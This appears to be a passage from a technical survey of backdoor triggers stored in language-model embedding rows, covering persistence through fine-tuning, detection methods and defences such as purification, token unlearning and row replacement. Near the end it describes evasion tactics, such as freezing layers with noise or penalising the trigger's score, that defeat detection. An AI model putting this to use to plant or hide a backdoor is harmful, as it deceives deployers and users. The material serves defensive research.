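Kurita and colleagues provide evidence that a row can matter more. In one comparison, their model differed from ordinary BERT only in the triggers' rows, so any backdoor effect had to come from those rows. After fine-tuning at the higher learning rate, the triggers still changed the classification of 39% of negative reviews, compared with 63% when other layers also carried the behaviour and 6% in a classifier without a backdoor. How much of a backdoor an untouched row preserves therefore depends on how the backdoor is divided between the row and the layers,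 which can differ from model to model.

Santillana's tool-call model is a converse case. It went from almost never writing a token to writing it reliably, although the token's row hardly moved. A behaviour can therefore change even when fine-tuning leaves the row nearly untouched.

### Simple triggers in newer language models

Most of these experiments used BERT classifiers, but Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested three small generative models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They gave each model a backdoor that made it refuse to answer a sentiment question when the prompt contained a fixed sequence of rare tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples of the same task for three passes.

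| Model | Tokens in the trigger | Success before | Success after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 15 | 87% | 4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 46% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the three models forgot these simple triggers almost completely, although one of them had learned its trigger poorly. After a further round of fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, the share of the behaviour that remained was below 30% in all three, so building a trigger from rare tokens did not guarantee that the behaviour would survive.

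The triggers' rows could have moved, so this is not a clean test of an unmoved row. All three models probably have tied embeddings, since Khilar lists the rest of the Llama 3.2 family and the instruction-tuned versions of both Qwen models as tied. But tying cannot explain the whole pattern, because one Qwen model kept 70% of its backdoor and the other kept none.

Cui and colleagues say that the clean data did not contain the trigger, but they do not report whether it contained any of the trigger's individual tokens. A trigger of 10 or 15 tokens is more likely than one of three to include a token that occurred in the data. The models differed in trigger length as well as in size and family, so the results do not show which of these made the difference.

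The clean examples closely resembled the triggered prompts. Both asked for the sentiment of a review and differed mainly in the trigger. Most of their vectors inside the network would then overlap strongly, which may be why correct answers to clean prompts displaced the refusal. Khilar's clean data also came from the same task as the backdoor, yet the behaviour survived almost fully. Khilar used one pass instead of three, frozen embeddings and a different payload, any of which could explain the difference. Other backdoors that Cui and colleagues tested on the same three models kept 99% to 100% of their success through both rounds of fine-tuning. The trigger's absence from the data therefore does little to predict whether a backdoor survives.

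### The missing experiment

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varies only whether the trigger occurs in the clean data, or only whether the input and output matrices are tied. The comparison by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues is closest to the first, but it used different tokens for the two conditions.

The effect of tying would be fairly easy to isolate. A researcher could take a tied model with a backdoor and copy its shared matrix, so that the input and output sides each have their own. The tied and untied versions would give identical answers at first. If both were then fine-tuned without weight decay on the same trigger-free data, the trigger's input row would move only in the tied version. If the backdoor survived better in one version, the difference could still come partly from the output side, because the untied version trains its output rows separately. Freezing the trigger's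 row in a second tied copy would help to check for this.

Adding the trigger to clean data changes both the trigger's row and the model's layers, so an experiment needs an extra condition to separate their effects. One copy of the model would train on text without the trigger, a second on text that contains it, and a third on the same text as the second but with the trigger's input row frozen. If the second and third copies lost the backdoor to the same degree, the change in the row would not matter, and the benefit of including the trigger would come from training the layers on text that contains it.

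## How can one find the untouched rows, and what can be done about them?

Anyone who has the fine-tuning data can find its absent tokens by counting. Without the data, one can compare the embedding matrix before and after fine-tuning. If there is no earlier checkpoint either, one can only look for rows that training has barely shaped. An ordinary fine-tune can leave tens of thousands of rows untouched, so an untouched row is not suspicious in itself, and defenders looking for triggers of hidden behaviour use other signs. Replacing a row helps only if the hidden behaviour depends on what the row contains.

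### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Subtracting each old row from the new one gives the row's change. Each cause leaves a different pattern:

| Cause | Change in the row | How to recognise it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent token, untied matrices, no weight decay | none | every entry is identical | frozen embeddings, or steps that rounding discarded |
| Decoupled weight decay | the row shrinks by a common factor | direction unchanged, same length ratio in many rows | deliberate rescaling of the matrix |
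| Softmax push in a tied model | nearly the same vector added to many rows | the changes of different rows point the same way | rare tokens get much of the same push |
| The token occurred | a change specific to that row | the change differs from those of absent tokens | momentum left over from earlier training |
| Rounding of small steps | a few isolated entries change | mostly small entries change | in a tied model, the token may be present or absent |

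Several causes can change a row at once. Suppose two absent tokens in a tied model start with the rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.3) and end with (0.35, 0.27) and (0.35, −0.27). Subtracting one row from the other cancels any shift they share. The difference shrank from (0, 0.6) to (0, 0.54), so decay multiplied the rows by 0.9. Decay alone would have taken the first row to (0.45, 0.27), but it ended at (0.35, 0.27), so the shared shift is (−0.10, 0).

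The same factor and shift predict that a third row, (0.2, 0.4), should end at (0.08, 0.36). If it ends at (0.15, 0.30) instead, the factor and shift don't explain the remaining change of (0.07, −0.06), and the row's token probably occurred in the data. The rows of reserved tokens that no text contains are good for estimating the factor and shift. The method works less well under SGD, where the shift varies with each token's probability.

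Publishing a model in bf16 can erase the evidence of weight decay. With a λ of 0.01, the shrinkage over the reference run is about a tenth of what it takes to change an entry's bf16 value. If the model also started from bf16 weights, every entry rounds back to its old value and the row looks unchanged.

Embedding entries that are identical in the base and fine-tuned models are only weak evidence that a token was absent from the fine-tuning data. Altaf compared released models with their base models and found that 14% of the differences were exactly zero for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 39% and 52% for two later training stages of OLMo. Altaf's main measurements leave out the embeddings, so absent tokens probably do not explain these zeros.

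Whole rows are more informative than single entries. If rounding left each entry unchanged with an independent probability of 97.7%, the chance that all 2,048 entries of a row stayed the same would be about 2 × 10⁻²¹. If that probability were 99.9%, the chance would be 13%, so the test fails when the learning rate is very low.

The comparison also requires the right starting checkpoint. Santillana first used a checkpoint from a different line of training, which gave saturated cosine similarities throughout, and then found the correct one in the training script. Santillana also recommends checking the attention matrices to confirm that training changed something, and advises against judging a row by its largest single change, because that depends on a few extreme entries.

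### Finding under-trained tokens without an earlier checkpoint

Land and Bartolo developed indicators for tokens that a model rarely or never saw in training. For an untied model, they measure the length of each input row. An unseen token's row either decays towards zero or stays at its starting length, which is usually small.

For a tied model, they use the direction that unseen tokens come to share through the softmax push. They average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders or the byte values F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8 text. Each token's score is then

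score = 1 − cosine similarity between its row and the average unused row

A low score suggests an under-trained token. If the average unused row is (−0.8, 0), a row of (−0.7, 0.2) scores 0.04 and a row of (0.3, 0.6) scores 1.45.

These scores rank tokens but do not provide a cutoff for calling one under-trained. Land and Bartolo therefore took the most suspicious 2% and prompted the model to repeat each token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. In OLMo v1.7, this procedure confirmed 175 of 993 candidates, while testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed only 16 more. The scores also correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data, which are public. Across the models examined, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

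How developers apply weight decay affects the length indicator:

- **OLMo v1.7** decays its embeddings, and the input rows of unseen tokens are close to zero.
- **Pythia and GPT-NeoX** decay only weights used in the current batch. Unseen rows keep a low but clearly non-zero length, which still identifies them.
- **OLMo v1** has no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output rows.

A token's input and output rows can also give conflicting evidence about whether the token was in the training data. For example, a marker that opens every text is common as input, but the model never has to predict it. In the Jamba model, such a marker had clearly been in the training data, yet the model gave it a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸.

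The indicators reflect all of a model's training, so they miss tokens that were common in pretraining and absent only from the last fine-tune. The row for "ledger", for example, would look normal. An attacker who picks a never-trained token as a trigger is therefore easier to catch with these indicators than one who picks an uncommon English word.

A model's behaviour may sometimes reveal that tokens were missing from its later training data. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined Chinese tokens that come from spam websites and that GPT models handle badly. When given one of these tokens, the models tend to produce others from the group. The proposed explanation is that the tokens appeared together in pretraining but received too little training later. A public web dataset contains pages with such sequences, but OpenAI's data are not public,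 so this remains an inference.

### What row lengths suggest about gpt-oss

In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Finke used row lengths to study OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. About 936 rows had a length near 2, far below the rest. These rows belong to 0.5% of the 201,088 tokens listed in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). The tokens were reserved tokens, byte values that valid text rarely or never contains, and one strange byte sequence. Finke concluded that they probably never occurred in training and that weight decay had shrunk their rows.

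The make-up of the group supports the first part of that conclusion. The second part is less certain, and one commenter objected that it assumes untied matrices and decoupled decay on the embeddings. Finke also suggested estimating the starting values from the spread of the short rows, and the number of training steps from their average length. But decay multiplies the spread and the average length by the same factor, so one can use them to estimate the starting size or the amount of decay only if the other is known from another source.

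Long rows are even harder to interpret. Many Chinese spam tokens in gpt-oss, though presumably rare, had unusually long rows. Finke asked several OpenAI models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows, and the models failed on many of them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that many of the longest rows in GPT-2, which has tied embeddings, belong to rare tokens, including some that never occur in a public corpus of 9 billion tokens. So although a short row can suggest an unseen token in an untied model with weight decay, a long row does not show that a token was common.

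The direction of a row carries information that its length does not. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes the output matrices of gpt-oss-120b and two smaller models into their main directions and lists the tokens most aligned with each. These groups of tokens give clues about what the training data contained, but they do not show whether a particular token was absent.

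### Searching for rows that moved too far

An attacker's training data contain the trigger much more often than normal text does, so its row may move unusually far. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, based a defence called embedding purification on this. The defender has a suspect BERT classifier and the original BERT, and gives each token the score

length of the row's change / ln(frequency of the token in normal text, or 20 if that is larger)

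The division is needed because the rows of common tokens also change a lot. If two rows change by 0.6, the row for a token with a frequency of 20 scores 0.20, while the row for a token with a frequency of a million scores 0.04. In a backdoored film-review classifier, the trigger scored 0.4353 and all other words scored below 0.1. The defender resets the 200 highest-scoring rows to their original values, so the method does not have to identify the trigger exactly.

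Purification helps only to the extent that the attack stored the backdoor in the trigger's row. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested purification by adding it to fine-pruning, which sets some weights to zero and then fine-tunes on clean data. Fine-pruning alone left all seven backdoors at 100% success. With purification, the three attacks that directly manipulated the trigger's row fell to about 11% on average. The other four, which used ordinary poisoned training, stayed at 100%.

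Their full defence also replaces a random share of all the other weights, including those in the layers, with the original BERT weights. It then fine-tunes the model on 64 clean examples. Average attack success on film reviews fell from 100% to 17%, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. Fine-tuning on the same 64 examples without replacing any weights left attack success at 100%.

An attacker can try to evade purification by keeping the row's change small. When the researchers applied strong weight decay to the trigger's embedding during poisoning, the full defence still reduced the attack's success rate to 22%, compared with 14% for the ordinary attack. The defence probably still worked largely because it also replaces weights in the layers. Both parts of the defence need a trustworthy copy of the original model.

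### Forcing the trigger's row to move

A defender who has the poisoned training data can use it to find the trigger's row. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) train only the embedding layer on the suspect data. With the other layers frozen, much more of what the model learns goes into the embedding rows. In one attack, trigger rows moved about 0.1 further than other rows, compared with 0.01 when the whole model was trained.

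The method repeats this in three rounds:

1. Train the embeddings of the full model and flag the tokens whose rows move furthest.
2. Do the same with a reduced model that contains only the embeddings and the classification head.
3. Repeat the second round after removing the tokens it flagged from the data, to expose less obvious triggers.

The defender then replaces the entries that changed most in each flagged row with the padding token's corresponding entries, and fine-tunes briefly on clean data. On film reviews, this cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 6%, while accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.4%. Triggers based on sentence structure were harder to remove, and their success rate fell from 90% to 24%. The method also worked on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, where the success rate of a fixed-sentence trigger was 5% afterward.

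The method works even if the original attack did not change the trigger's row, because the defender's own training moves that row. But the defender's data must contain the trigger, so someone who downloads a finished model and has only clean data cannot use the method.

### Finding a trigger whose row never moved

Khilar showed that one can find a trigger even if its embedding has not changed, by looking at changes in the layers that process the trigger. The method requires the suspect model, its base model and about six clean fine-tunes of the same base, but it does not run the suspect model.

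For each token, the method takes the vector that the base model passes into a layer and multiplies it by the change in the layer's weights. The length of the result measures how strongly fine-tuning altered the layer's response to that token. This raw score is misleading because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardises them:

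standard score = (raw score − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

For example, "the" might have a raw score of 2.0 and "ledger" only 1.0. If clean models average 1.9 for "the" with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.4 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard scores are 0.5 for "the" and 6 for "ledger". The method takes each token's highest score within the first nine layers and returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. In a comparison, it found a trigger token for all three backdoors with standardisation and for none without it.

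Khilar then tried to defeat the method. The table gives the results for the two main models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, though some attacks were tested on only one.

| How the attacker trained the model | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| First six layers frozen | 12 of 14 |
| First six layers frozen, then retrained on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| First 13 layers frozen | 4 of 8 |
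| First 13 layers frozen, then filled with harmless changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalty on the trigger's raw score during training | 0 of 8 |

The last two attacks are serious weaknesses because they can leave the backdoor fully effective. All eight backdoors tested with random noise in the frozen layers still worked fully, and the penalty reduced neither the backdoor's success nor ordinary accuracy. In every penalised model, the trigger still ranked first at some individual layer, so a longer list of candidates might include it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would produce. The standardised method has also not been tested on models with more than 0.5 billion weights, and all the backdoors used the same artificial task.

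Once the token is known, the simplest defence is to delete it from prompts. In six models, this reduced the backdoor's average success from 100% to 5% without lowering accuracy on clean prompts. Editing the weights so that the early layers ignore the token reduced average success to 10% and lowered accuracy by about two points. But the filter has to run wherever the model is used, and it also deletes the word from legitimate text, whereas the edit is copied along with the model.

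### Adding text that covers the missing tokens

If the trigger is unknown, a defender can list the tokens absent from the fine-tuning data and add clean text that contains them. Training on this text updates both the tokens' input rows and the layers that process them.

The amount of text to add depends on how many tokens are missing. The Qwen2.5-7B run discussed earlier may have left about 95,000 input rows without a gradient. Adding one example for each row would take about 20 times the run's 4,800 examples, although a single text can cover several missing tokens. One occurrence also changes a row only slightly, even with Adam.

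The BERT experiments described earlier are the closest evidence on whether adding text with the missing tokens helps, and their results are mixed. In Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' experiment, triggers that occurred in the clean data survived poorly, but in Shen and colleagues' experiment, the trigger "the" kept working. Neither team added text to cover missing tokens. Text that covers the tokens one by one also leaves out the full trigger phrase, so a backdoor that needs the whole phrase may survive.

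### Replacing rows

Resetting a row to its pretrained value sounds like a natural remedy, but it can fail completely. Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of replacing the rows they had flagged in a film-review classifier:

| Treatment of the flagged rows | Success of a fixed-sentence trigger | Success of a sentence-structure trigger | Accuracy with the fixed-sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
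| None | 100% | 87% | 91.0% |
| Reset to pretrained rows | 99.9% | 44% | 90.9% |
| Add random noise | 14% | 26% | 88.9% |
| Replace with the padding row | 5% | 30% | 90.2% |
| Replace only the most changed entries with padding | 6% | 25% | 90.7% |

As in Shen and colleagues' embedding swap, the fixed-sentence backdoor survived the reset because the model's layers still responded to the ordinary embeddings of the trigger's words. Padding worked because it removed those embeddings.

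Padding also removes what the model has learned about a word. Accuracy fell only slightly here because the defender replaced a limited set of flagged rows in a classifier. A defender who knows only which rows are untouched would have to overwrite the embeddings of thousands of useful words.

Replacing every untouched row with their average has the same problem, because the model can no longer distinguish their tokens in its input. A tied model also gives them all the same score in its output. Moving each row only part of the way towards the average would preserve some of the differences between them, including part of whatever identifies the trigger. None of the backdoor studies discussed here tested either method.

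Rows that were never properly trained are easier to deal with, because ordinary users rarely need their tokens. Land and Bartolo suggest filtering these tokens from the input of deployed models. They recommend preventing the problem in later models by building the vocabulary from text similar to the training data and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run.

### Keeping rows fixed on purpose

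Developers sometimes want old rows to stay unchanged, for example while training newly added tokens. Zero gradients alone do not guarantee this. A reliable method is to save a copy of the rows and write it back after every optimiser step, as the Gnani.AI team did.

A bf16 copy of Santillana's matrix of 67 million entries takes only about 134 megabytes. Switching off weight decay and starting with a fresh optimiser protects absent tokens without a copy. This works only in an untied model, and it does not protect the input rows of tokens that occur in the fine-tuning data.

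Restoring the rows does not clear the optimiser's running averages. If the gradients are not set to zero, momentum keeps building and can move the rows as soon as the developer stops restoring them. Resetting the optimiser state for those rows at that point prevents this movement. Restoration also preserves anything an attacker wrote into the rows, so it should start from a checkpoint the developer trusts.
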